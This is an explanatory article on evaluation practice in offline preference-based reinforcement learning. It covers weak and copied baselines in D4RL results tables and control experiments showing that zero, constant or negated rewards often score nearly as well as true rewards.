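# Weak and copied baselines in preference-based reinforcement learning

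## Preference-based reinforcement learning and how new methods are compared

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula for the reward, a number that scores every step the agent takes, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Most people can recognise a good backflip, but very few could define one in terms of joint angles. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. Developers train language models on the same principle, so which preference method works best also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

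Papers that propose a new method usually support it with a table in which it scores higher than older methods on shared datasets. The strength of this evidence depends on where the older methods' scores came from and whether what the new method improves affects scores on those datasets.

### States, actions and rewards

At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, the state consists mostly of joint angles and speeds. The agent picks an action $a_t$, here the forces at the joints, according to its policy $\pi$. The environment gives back a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to the next state. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards from now on:

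$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Many algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. They move each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$.

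Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, with no new interaction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) explains that this is useful because trying out a half-trained policy on a real robot or in a real warehouse can be costly or dangerous. However, Q-learning updates its value estimates using the maximum over all possible actions, including those that never occur in the data. The network can only extrapolate the values of those actions, and the maximum tends to select the ones it overestimates. An agent with access to the environment would try the overrated action, get a poor reward and correct the estimate. An offline agent cannot do this, so the error spreads to the values of earlier states.

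Offline methods therefore stay close to the data. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded actions and ignores reward. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of actions outside the dataset. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Kostrikov and colleagues, never evaluates such actions. It has become the usual choice in preference-based work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, attributes its popularity to its simplicity, stability and effectiveness on this kind of task.

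IQL has three parts. It first learns a state value $V(s)$ by minimising an asymmetric squared error over the actions in the dataset:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\;u^2\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ this gives the ordinary mean. With $\tau = 0.7$, the value Kostrikov and colleagues used for walking robots, actions better than $V$ get weight 0.7 and worse ones 0.3. If the data for some state contain two actions equally often, worth 0 and 10, the mean is 5, but the loss at $\tau = 0.7$ is smallest where $0.7(10 - V) = 0.3V$, so $V = 7$. At $\tau = 0.9$ it would be 9. Raising $\tau$ thus moves the estimate towards the value of the best action in the dataset, and the estimate still uses only actions in the dataset. IQL then trains $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, and finally trains a policy to imitate the dataset's actions, each weighted by $\exp(\beta(Q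 - V))$. At $\beta = 3$, an action half a point better than $V$ gets about twenty times the weight of one half a point worse. At $\beta = 0$ every action gets the same weight and IQL becomes behavioural cloning.

### From comparisons to a policy

In the preference setting, the dataset has no rewards, or the researchers hide them. The standard two-stage method fits a reward function to the comparisons, then runs an offline algorithm on that reward function.

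Researchers first cut short segments from the recorded behaviour, usually show them as video clips, and ask a labeller which of two is better. A label $y = 1$ means that segment $\sigma^1$ is better, $y = 0$ means that $\sigma^0$ is better, and $y = 0.5$ means a tie. Kim and colleagues labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves, which took at most ten minutes for most datasets and one to two hours for the rest. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used crowdsourced labels for several of its tasks. Many papers use no human labellers. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from a "scripted teacher", a program that compares segments using the benchmark's hidden reward. Kim and colleagues checked scripted labels against their own and found that the two often disagreed,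 partly because the program did not account for context such as the direction the robot was heading.

Next comes the reward. Almost everyone models the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Let $\hat r_\psi$ be a neural network with weights $\psi$ that assigns a reward to each state and action. The model's probability that a labeller prefers $\sigma^1$ is

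$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^0_t, a^0_t)}$$

Training adjusts $\psi$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gave high probability to the labels that people actually chose:

$$L(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-y)\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) + y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0)\right]$$

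For example, the network might give the three steps of segment $\sigma^0$ rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 1, and the three steps of $\sigma^1$ rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, a total of 2. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers $\sigma^1$ is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 0.73$. The loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the labeller chose $\sigma^1$, and 1.31 if the labeller chose $\sigma^0$. In the second case, training will push the two totals towards each other and eventually make the total for $\sigma^0$ the larger one.

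Only the difference between the segments' total rewards matters. Adding 1 to the reward at every step of both segments leaves the probability at 0.73, so comparisons of equally long segments can't determine a constant in the reward. This is harmless when all episodes have the same length. But in Hopper an episode ends when the robot falls, so a constant bonus for each step rewards staying upright.

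In the second stage, researchers label every step in the full dataset with the fitted reward and run the offline algorithm as if that reward were the true one. Yuan et al. and Kim et al. both do this with IQL.

New methods mostly change the first stage. The simplest learned reward, the Markovian reward model (MR), is a small network that scores each state-action pair on its own. Preference Transformer replaces it with a larger network that also takes earlier steps as input and gives some steps more weight than others. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) trains several reward networks and uses their disagreements to choose which pairs to show the labeller. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) sorts segments into ranked lists, so that a few answers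 yield many pairs. Since the second stage is meant to be the same for every method, researchers attribute a higher final score to a better reward.

The same scheme applies to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the two segments are two complete answers to one prompt. Labellers pick the better answer, and a reward model, itself usually a language model, learns to predict their choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher, commonly with a penalty for moving too far from the original. In the classic version, the model writes fresh answers during reinforcement learning, so the training is not strictly offline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

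### How a results table is made

Most of the tables at issue use datasets from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). The "medium" datasets for the walking robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d each contain a million steps recorded from a partly trained policy. The "medium-replay" datasets contain every step the policy took while training to that level, about 200,000 for Hopper. The "medium-expert" datasets contain equal amounts of mediocre and expert behaviour. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and is rewarded only when it reaches the goal.

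To fill one cell of a table, researchers train a policy on one dataset, run it in the simulator for a number of episodes and average the returns. They repeat this with several seeds, the numbers that fix the randomness of a run, and report the mean and standard deviation. Fu and colleagues used three seeds, Yuan and colleagues five, Choi and colleagues six, and Kim and colleagues eight. In preference-based work, the returns are normally calculated with the benchmark's own hidden reward, so the score doesn't measure whether the labellers would have liked the result. Kim and colleagues tested that separately by comparing the trained agents on video.

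Raw returns differ enormously between robots, so D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Hopper reference returns of −20.27 for a random policy and 3,234.3 for the expert. Fu and colleagues measured a return of 923.5 for behavioural cloning on hopper-medium. The normalised score is therefore $100 \times 943.77 / 3254.57 = 29.0$, which matches their table. Scores above 100 are possible because the "expert" is just one trained policy.

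Each column of the table shows one method, either the new one or a baseline, which is an existing method it is compared with. Bold type or shading marks the best score in each row. Here are Kim and colleagues' walking-robot results for three ways of supplying the reward to IQL.

| Dataset | Benchmark's own reward | MR | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 83.06 ± 15.80 | 11.56 ± 30.27 | 84.54 ± 4.07 |
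| hopper-medium-expert | 73.55 ± 41.47 | 57.75 ± 23.70 | 68.96 ± 33.86 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 73.11 ± 8.07 | 72.07 ± 1.96 | 71.27 ± 10.30 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 107.75 ± 2.02 | 108.32 ± 3.87 | 110.13 ± 0.21 |
| Average | 84.37 | 62.43 | 83.72 |

In the table's bottom row, Preference Transformer beats the simple reward model by 21 points and nearly matches the true reward. But 18 of those 21 points come from the top row, where the simple model averaged 11.56 with a standard deviation of 30. On the two Walker2d datasets, the methods are within about two points of each other. So the claim that Preference Transformer does better on walking robots depends largely on eight runs of one baseline on one dataset. The AntMaze results are better evidence for the new method, because it averaged 49 against 20 and led on all four datasets, two from a medium-sized maze and two from a large one.

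### Four faults

Researchers in other parts of machine learning re-examined such tables earlier. In 2018, Lucic and colleagues found that most variants of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images, reached similar scores once each had enough tuning. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reported in 2019 that simple methods often beat recent neural recommender systems. In 2020, Musgrave and colleagues reported that years of published gains in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar items close together, were marginal under equal conditions.

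In offline and preference-based reinforcement learning, four faults deserve separate names, because the remedy for one does nothing for the others.

**An under-tuned baseline** is one that a reasonable search over its hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, would have improved. Fu and colleagues ran the methods in their original D4RL table at default settings wherever they could. This was a sensible way to launch a benchmark, but it doesn't reliably show how well a method can perform. They knew that settings matter a great deal, and recommended tuning on one group of tasks and reporting scores on another. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) varied IQL's $\tau$ and the order in which it trains its networks, and found performance highly sensitive to both. The official configuration was already the best one, so anyone who ran IQL differently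 was using a weaker baseline.

**A copied score** is a number taken from an earlier paper instead of being measured again. Copying saves computing time and is harmless if everything else stayed the same, but often it did not. D4RL's datasets exist in several versions, and Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out that two earlier papers had compared CQL scores from the "-v0" version with their own results on "-v2", where scores are generally higher. When Kostrikov and colleagues used "-v2" throughout, CQL scored a total of 698.5 over nine walking datasets, more than any other method in their table, including their own. The corresponding CQL scores in the 2020 D4RL table total 575.2.

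*Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a CQL row that matches the normalised table in the 2020 D4RL paper in all nine entries, to the decimal, while its behavioural-cloning row matches the "-v2" results of Kostrikov and colleagues. Copying is the only likely explanation, and it may have carried over an error. The raw CQL returns in the D4RL paper normalise to 79.2 on hopper-medium and 58.0 on walker2d-medium, but the paper's normalised table swaps these two numbers, and so does the 2025 table.

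**Copied hyperparameters** are harder to spot, because the researchers did run the baseline, but with settings that somebody else had chosen for a different purpose. Yuan and colleagues state that all their IQL settings follow the original benchmark configurations, and Kim and colleagues likewise kept those of the original implementation. Kostrikov and colleagues had picked $\beta = 3$ for walking robots under the true reward, after rescaling it. A learned reward can have quite a different scale, and IQL's weights depend on $\beta(Q - V)$, so a reward ten times as large has the same effect on them as a $\beta$ ten times as large. Using one setting for every reward model can therefore make a comparison unfair, because if two models produce rewards of different scales, the setting may suit one and severely hurt performance with the other. Copied settings can turn out to be good, but confirming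 that requires a hyperparameter search.

If a dataset cannot reveal the claimed improvement, scores on it are uninformative, however carefully every method was tuned. Shin and colleagues trained policies on hopper-medium with advantage-weighted regression, the weighted imitation that IQL uses for its last step. The policy earned a return of 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with the same constant in place of every reward. A random policy gets 18. Cautious offline methods tend to stay within the data, a tendency known as survival instinct, so if the data show decent hopping, the policy hops decently whatever the reward. Choi and colleagues observed in 2024 that most papers on offline preference learning had nonetheless tested their methods on D4RL. An easy check is to train a policy with all rewards set to zero and report its score, as *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward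 Learning from Preferences* (2026) does for every offline task. Where that score is close to the one under the true reward, a high score for a learned reward is no evidence that it captured preferences.

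## Experiments that replace the reward with a meaningless one

In experiments on learned rewards, a policy trained with a meaningless reward is a control, like the placebo group in a drug trial. It shows how high a policy scores without any information from the reward.

Shin and colleagues ran this control on 17 D4RL tasks before testing their own preference method. An early version of their work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), already included it, so the warning came soon after D4RL was released.

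### Constant and zero rewards on D4RL

For each task, Shin and colleagues trained policies with the true rewards, with the dataset's average reward at every step, and with zero at every step. They scored all of these policies by the true reward, and also scored a policy that acts at random. To decide whether the reward had mattered, they computed a degradation percentage. Let $J_{\text{true}}$ be the return after training with the true rewards, and let $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest of the three uninformed returns (constant reward, zero reward, random policy). Then

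$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(J_{\text{true}} - J_{\max},\ 0)}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\min}} \times 100\%$$

The numerator is how much the true reward adds to the best uninformed result. The outer maximum sets negative values to zero. Here are three of the 17 rows.

| Task | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
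| HalfCheetah-medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 1045.6 | 1127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

In Maze2D-umaze, where a ball has to roll to a target in a small maze, the true reward adds 104.4 − 56.5 = 47.9 out of a possible 104.4 − 49.5 = 54.9. Without the true reward, the policy is hardly better than random. In HalfCheetah-medium, the true reward adds only 111.6 out of a possible 4381.8, so a policy trained without it achieves nearly all of the possible gain. In Hopper-medium-replay, the constant reward did better than the true one, so the formula gives zero.

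Shin and colleagues set the threshold at 20% to leave room for a good learned reward to stand out. They kept five tasks: two mazes, a traffic-merging simulation, a kitchen task for a robot arm, and HalfCheetah-random, whose data come from a random policy. HalfCheetah-random falls just short of the threshold, at 19.98% before rounding, and the paper reports a degradation of 16.7% for a kitchen task they left out, even though the constant reward beat the true one. The main result doesn't depend on these cases, since the other nine walking-robot datasets all stayed below 12%.

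Shin and colleagues then compared five ways of choosing which pairs to show the labeller, on a scale where the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0. On HalfCheetah-medium, the five methods scored between 94.4 and 103.0. The constant reward scored 97.5 on the same scale, so these results are no basis for ranking the methods, or even for concluding that any of them learned something. On Maze2D-umaze, the methods scored between 61.3 and 93.5 and the constant reward scored about 13, so the methods had clearly learned something about the goal there.

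### Why imitation is often enough

The policies in these tables come from advantage-weighted regression (AWR). AWR weights recorded actions the same way IQL's last step does, but uses the return $G$ that followed each action instead of the estimate $Q$. When every reward is zero, $G$ and $V$ are both zero, so every action gets the same weight and AWR becomes behavioural cloning.

A constant reward has the same effect on HalfCheetah, where all episodes are equally long, but not on Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls. Shin and colleagues write that a terminal state "will leak information". With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, an action followed by 50 more steps has a return of 39.5 and one followed by 500 more has a return of 99.3, so AWR gives more weight to actions that kept the robot upright.

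In Hopper-random, the policy earned more with a constant reward (129.8) than with the true reward (123.3), but only 29.1 with zero reward. A random policy gets 18.3. The formula uses the best uninformed result, so it gives this dataset 0%. If zero were the only control, the figure would be 90%. The constant reward is somewhat informative here because Hopper's true reward includes a bonus of 1 for every step the robot stays up.

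Preference comparisons do not determine the constant added to the reward at each step, so a learned reward may include one that the labellers' preferences do not imply. A zero-reward control would not show the effect of this constant, so a study on Hopper or Walker2d should also include a control with a constant positive reward.

### What a weak learner does to the inference

Some of the true-reward scores in the AWR table are strangely low. AWR scored 4096.0 on HalfCheetah-medium but 467.8 on HalfCheetah-expert, where the data are far better. Its 571.7 on Hopper-expert is a normalised score of about 18. On both expert datasets, the policies fell far short of the experts they learned from, whichever reward was used in training. The table also averages only three seeds and gives no measure of spread, so it does not establish that a constant is better than the true reward on Hopper-medium-replay.

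Shin and colleagues write that a trivial reward often leads to expert performance on expert data. Their AWR results can't support this claim, but their appendix has stronger evidence. There they repeat the test with three more offline algorithms: CQL, and BCQ and BEAR, which keep the policy close to the recorded actions. On HalfCheetah-expert, BEAR scored 11,329 with the true reward, 11,269 with the constant reward and 10,628 with zero reward. This is good evidence that the reward hardly matters on that dataset, because BEAR was a strong enough learner to have shown a difference.

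A low degradation percentage is ambiguous when the learner is weak. The data may be enough without a reward, or the algorithm may have failed to use the reward it had. On the medium-sized maze, BEAR earned 18.6 with the true reward, less than the random policy's 44.8, so the formula gives 0%. AWR's degradation on the same maze was 86.3%, which shows that the maze does need a reward and that BEAR could not solve it.

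The same thing happened to AWR on HalfCheetah-medium-replay:

| Algorithm | True reward | Constant | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWR | 4138.2 | 3934.7 | 3830.2 |
| CQL | 5602.9 | 1145.4 | −512.2 |

CQL benefited more from the true reward than AWR did, and lost most of its score without it. Someone who looked only at the AWR row would have discarded a dataset on which a reward can make a large difference.

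A large drop in performance shows that the reward matters on a dataset, but a small drop shows only that one algorithm, with one group of settings, made little use of the reward. That narrower result is enough to judge a published preference method if the control uses the method's own offline algorithm and settings. A control that uses AWR is weak evidence about a method that trains its policies with IQL.

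### Random and negated rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test that included misleading rewards as well as uninformative ones. They replaced the true reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, or its own negative, so that an agent lost points for running forward well. They trained around 16,000 agents on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. The five algorithms were IQL, CQL, Decision Transformer (which predicts actions from a target return) and two provably cautious algorithms, ATAC and PSPI. Each final score is an average over ten seeds with 50 episodes each.

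The table gives some of their normalised scores.

| Dataset | Cloning | ATAC: true | ATAC: zero | ATAC: negated | IQL: true | IQL: zero | IQL: negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 57.4 | 53.1 | 63.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 | 61.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 72.7 | 111.0 | 106.2 | 70.7 |
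| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 94.8 | 56.5 | 37.9 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 96.8 | 92.9 | 89.3 |

On halfcheetah-expert, changing the reward makes little difference to the score. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC and IQL both lose around 40 points or more when the rewards are set to zero. The effect also varies a lot between algorithms. On walker2d-medium-expert, CQL scored 109.3 with the true reward and 0.8 with zero reward, while IQL still scored 106.2 with zero reward.

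The hopper-medium results are unusual because imitation can't explain them: the policy did much better than the examples it learned from. ATAC scored 94.0 with zero rewards, about 40 points more than behavioural cloning on the same data, and 91.5 when the reward penalised good running.

### Survival instinct and positive data bias

Li and colleagues explain this by the combination of a cautious algorithm and data in which staying in familiar states happens to be good. They illustrate both with a grid world where an agent gets +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. In the recorded data, trajectories that touch lava stop at once, while the others run to the end of the episode. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever.

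The algorithm estimates values backwards through time. It starts with very low values for everything it has no data on, and subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action that occurs $n$ times in a state. An action with 4 records gets five times the penalty of one with 100. A path into the lava soon runs out of records, so it gets a very low value whatever the reward labels are. The paths that reach the key have the longest records. The agent learned to go to the key with zero, random and negated rewards. Behavioural cloning, which copies bad moves along with good ones, failed.

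The general argument starts from how a pessimistic algorithm judges a policy, namely by a lower bound on its return. Outside the data, the reward could be anything, including something terrible. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, let $\tilde r$ be the possibly wrong reward in the dataset, and let $c_\mu(s,a)$ be 1 for pairs that never occur in the data and 0 for the rest. The rewards $\tilde r - \lambda c_\mu$, for any penalty $\lambda \geq 0$, all agree with the dataset. To do well under every one of them, even for a large $\lambda$, a policy must almost never leave the data. The algorithm thus behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem that nobody gave it:

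$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c_\mu} \leq 0$$

Here $V^\pi_f$ is the expected discounted sum of $f$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$ from the start. The constraint differs from imitation because it covers the agent's whole future. For example, a recorded action may lead to a fall twenty steps later, after which there are no more data. Behavioural cloning copies the action anyway, while a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm avoids it. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct.

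Survival helps only if the policies that survive are good ones. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\pi^*$ the best policy under it. For a class $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of possible wrong rewards, let $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ contain every policy that solves the constrained problem for $\tilde r$ to within $\delta$. The data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if, for every $\delta \geq 0$,

$$\max_{\tilde r \in \tilde{\mathcal R}}\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)} \left( V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi} \right) \leq \epsilon + O(\delta)$$

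A wrong reward can do little damage if, even with the most harmful reward in the class, the worst policy that (nearly) solves the constrained problem loses at most about $\epsilon$ compared with the best policy. Data from an optimal policy are infinitely biased in this sense, because the only way to stay within them is to act optimally. By the main theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a near-optimal policy from any reward in the class, provided that the data cover everything the optimal policy would do. The error shrinks as the dataset and the pessimism grow.

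For data from mediocre policies, Li and colleagues point to a length bias. In most Hopper and Walker2d datasets, longer episodes have higher returns because a bad episode ends in a fall. Episode lengths on hopper-medium fit this explanation well. The policy that collected the data stayed up for 457 steps on average, behavioural cloning for 541, and ATAC with the true reward for 808. With zero rewards, ATAC stayed up for 999.7 of a possible 1,000 steps.

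The bias can also come from how researchers set up a task. In Meta-World, Li and colleagues ended each episode when the arm reached its goal, which the algorithm treats as staying at the goal forever, and cut off failed attempts after 500 steps. With this setup, ATAC inserted a peg successfully in 82% of trials with the true reward, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with the negated reward, against 58% for behavioural cloning. They note that data from the unmodified environment, where every episode has the same length, generally lack this bias. Even in the modified version, zero rewards cut ATAC's success rate at opening a drawer from 72% to 35%.

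### Two complications in the survival experiments

The proofs cover ATAC and PSPI, but not IQL, which most preference papers use. The evidence for IQL comes only from the experiments, and on Hopper and Walker2d these changed both the reward and the data. In the datasets with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the steps where the robot falls, because otherwise an agent could stay within the data by falling. To measure the effect of the deletion alone, they also trained on the shortened data with the true reward. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC's score fell only from 101.5 to 99.4, so its drop to 65.7 with zero rewards is due to the reward. IQL's score fell from 61.0 to 6.1, below the 16.5 it got with zero rewards, so its low scores in that row of the table don't show that it needed the reward. The HalfCheetah rows don't have this problem, because HalfCheetah has no early endings to delete.

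The other complication is tuning. For every algorithm except Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each combination of dataset and reward, and kept the one that scored best under the true reward on two seeds. They then reported results on ten new seeds, which avoids picking a lucky run, but the choice of settings still gave the supposedly uninformed agents some help from the true reward. The control is therefore too strong unless the preference method under test was tuned the same way.

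IQL's high scores with zero rewards are easier to interpret than its low ones. On walker2d-medium-expert, IQL scored between about 108 and 110 with each of the three rewards that Kim and colleagues compared, and Li and colleagues got 106.2 with zero rewards. The implementations differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but it would be rash to treat Kim and colleagues' scores on this dataset as evidence about any of the three rewards.

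### A score for data bias

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers train with wrong rewards as well as the true one, and summarise the results in a single number. Let $\hat J^*$ be an estimate of the best possible return, and let $J_{\text{zero}}$, $J_{\text{rand}}$ and $J_{\text{neg}}$ be the true returns of policies trained with zero, random and negated rewards:

$$\text{estimated positive bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}),\ 0\}}$$

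ATAC's worst score on hopper-medium with any of the three wrong rewards is 91.5. If we take the reference expert's score of 100 as the best possible, the estimated bias is 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12. If an algorithm reaches the expert's score with all three wrong rewards, the denominator is zero and the estimated bias is infinite, as it is for ATAC on hopper-expert and walker2d-expert.

A high bias is a good reason to distrust a dataset, but a low bias doesn't show that the reward matters there, because the measure leaves out the result with the true reward. ATAC's worst scores on halfcheetah-medium and halfcheetah-medium-expert are 41.4 and 41.0, so both datasets have a bias of 1.7. But ATAC scores only 8 points higher with the true reward than with zero reward on halfcheetah-medium (51.2 against 43.1), and 45 points higher on halfcheetah-medium-expert. The degradation formula, applied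 to these true-reward and zero-reward scores with a random policy at 0, gives 16% and 49%. Degradation is the better measure for deciding whether a dataset can test a learned reward.

### When the reward does matter

Both studies found that rewards matter most when the data contain many different behaviours. In the Maze2D data, a ball rolls to one random target after another, so imitation produces aimless rolling, and only a reward can identify the target that counts. The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d contain several ways to survive, some much better than others. Halfcheetah-medium-expert contains surviving trajectories whose scores range from 0 to nearly 100. Li and colleagues conclude that more diverse data, which researchers usually want, can hurt performance if the reward is poor.

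Another control is to train policies for opposite preferences on the same data. Shin and colleagues did this with a cart that carries a swinging pole, using 1,000 random trajectories of 200 steps each. In the data, the pole spun clockwise for 71 steps on average and counter-clockwise for 72. A policy trained on preferences for clockwise spinning spun the pole clockwise for 128 steps, and one trained on the opposite preferences spun it counter-clockwise for 190. A fixed meaningless reward could not have produced both behaviours from one dataset, so the preferences must have caused the difference.

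Among later preference papers, Choi and colleagues cite both studies as their reason for building new datasets. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* keeps D4RL but plots its zero-reward scores next to those for the true reward, so readers can see the gap between them and where the learned rewards fall. Researchers who train language models have also tried random rewards.

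A learned reward that makes no difference on D4RL may still be a good one. Shin and colleagues' reward models for Hopper correctly predicted between 92% and 97% of comparisons they had not been trained on, so they had learned the scripted labeller's preferences well. Yet on most Hopper datasets, AWR did about as well with a constant reward. *Subspace Inference* reports a similar result when comparing whole methods. The methods' reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted new preferences, but the policies trained on them performed about equally. The better reward models might well have produced better policies with more varied data, or with an agent that could try out new behaviour, where the survival instinct no longer compensates for a bad reward. Accuracy on new comparisons can support a claim about the reward model itself, but showing that the model leads to better behaviour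 requires a dataset where the zero-reward and constant-reward policies clearly fall short.

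## How much room for improvement the standard datasets leave

A dataset can fail to show which method is best even when every method learns from the true reward. *D5RL* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) described D4RL's tasks as "increasingly saturated in performance" and proposed a replacement. Whether that description is accurate depends on what saturation means and which part of D4RL a paper uses.

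### What D4RL contains

Fu and colleagues launched D4RL with results on 42 datasets from seven domains.

| Domain | Task | Datasets | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Roll a ball to a target | 3 | Path planner |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot to a target | 6 | Path planner steering a trained walker |
| Gym-MuJoCo | Run with Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d | 12 | Random, half-trained and expert policies |
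| Adroit | Hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball with a robot hand | 12 | People, policies that imitate them, expert policies |
| FrankaKitchen | Operate a microwave, kettle and cabinets with a robot arm | 3 | People |
| Flow | Control cars to keep traffic moving | 4 | Model of human drivers, random policies |
| CARLA | Drive a car using camera images | 2 | Hand-written controllers |

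Earlier benchmarks took their data from policies that were still being trained. Fu and colleagues wanted data closer to what a company or hospital might have, such as human demonstrations and logs of behaviour with no particular goal. They kept the Gym-MuJoCo robots mainly for consistency with older work, even though Wu, Tucker and Nachum had found in 2019 that the datasets then in use could not distinguish simple baselines from newer algorithms.

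Many later papers nevertheless rely on the Gym-MuJoCo datasets, usually calling them "locomotion". *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) uses nine of them for its D4RL comparison, and *Compositional Average Velocity Modeling for Efficient Diffusion Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses locomotion and AntMaze. *Less is More* (2026) covers five domains and adds two "ultra" mazes. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) report in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* that hardly anyone uses the other two domains, Flow and CARLA.

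### Three meanings of saturation

A benchmark may be saturated because scores are close to the maximum achievable, or because the gap between the leading methods is smaller than the variation between runs of a single method. Scores may also barely depend on the ability that a paper claims to improve, even when they are far below the maximum. On halfcheetah-medium, for example, most methods score around 50, yet setting all rewards to zero lowered ATAC's score by only 8 points.

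*Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) compares its method, BPR, with nine others, using their published scores. Despite its name, BPR learns from the benchmark's own reward. The table shows BPR and the three strongest recent competitors. ReBRAC adds an imitation penalty to a standard algorithm, XQL estimates the value of the best action in the data, and Diffusion-QL uses a diffusion model as its policy.

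| Dataset | ReBRAC | XQL | Diffusion-QL | BPR | Gap between best two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 65.6 | 48.3 | 51.1 | 53.7 ± 1.4 | 11.9 |
| hopper-medium | 102.0 | 74.2 | 90.5 | 101.3 ± 1.1 | 0.7 |
| walker2d-medium | 82.5 | 84.2 | 87.0 | 91.1 ± 3.7 | 4.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 51.0 | 45.2 | 47.8 | 50.9 ± 0.6 | 0.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 98.1 | 100.7 | 101.3 | 102.0 ± 4.9 | 0.7 |
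| walker2d-medium-replay | 77.3 | 82.2 | 95.5 | 97.4 ± 2.7 | 1.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 101.1 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 103.8 ± 4.3 | 2.7 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 107.0 | 111.2 | 111.1 | 110.9 ± 5.2 | 0.1 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 111.6 | 112.7 | 110.1 | 110.8 ± 0.2 | 1.1 |

The medium-expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d leave little room for improvement, with all four methods scoring between 107 and 113. Scores can exceed 100, but they have almost stopped rising. CQL scored 111.0 on the original version of walker2d-medium-expert in 2020, and the best score in the 2025 table is 112.7.

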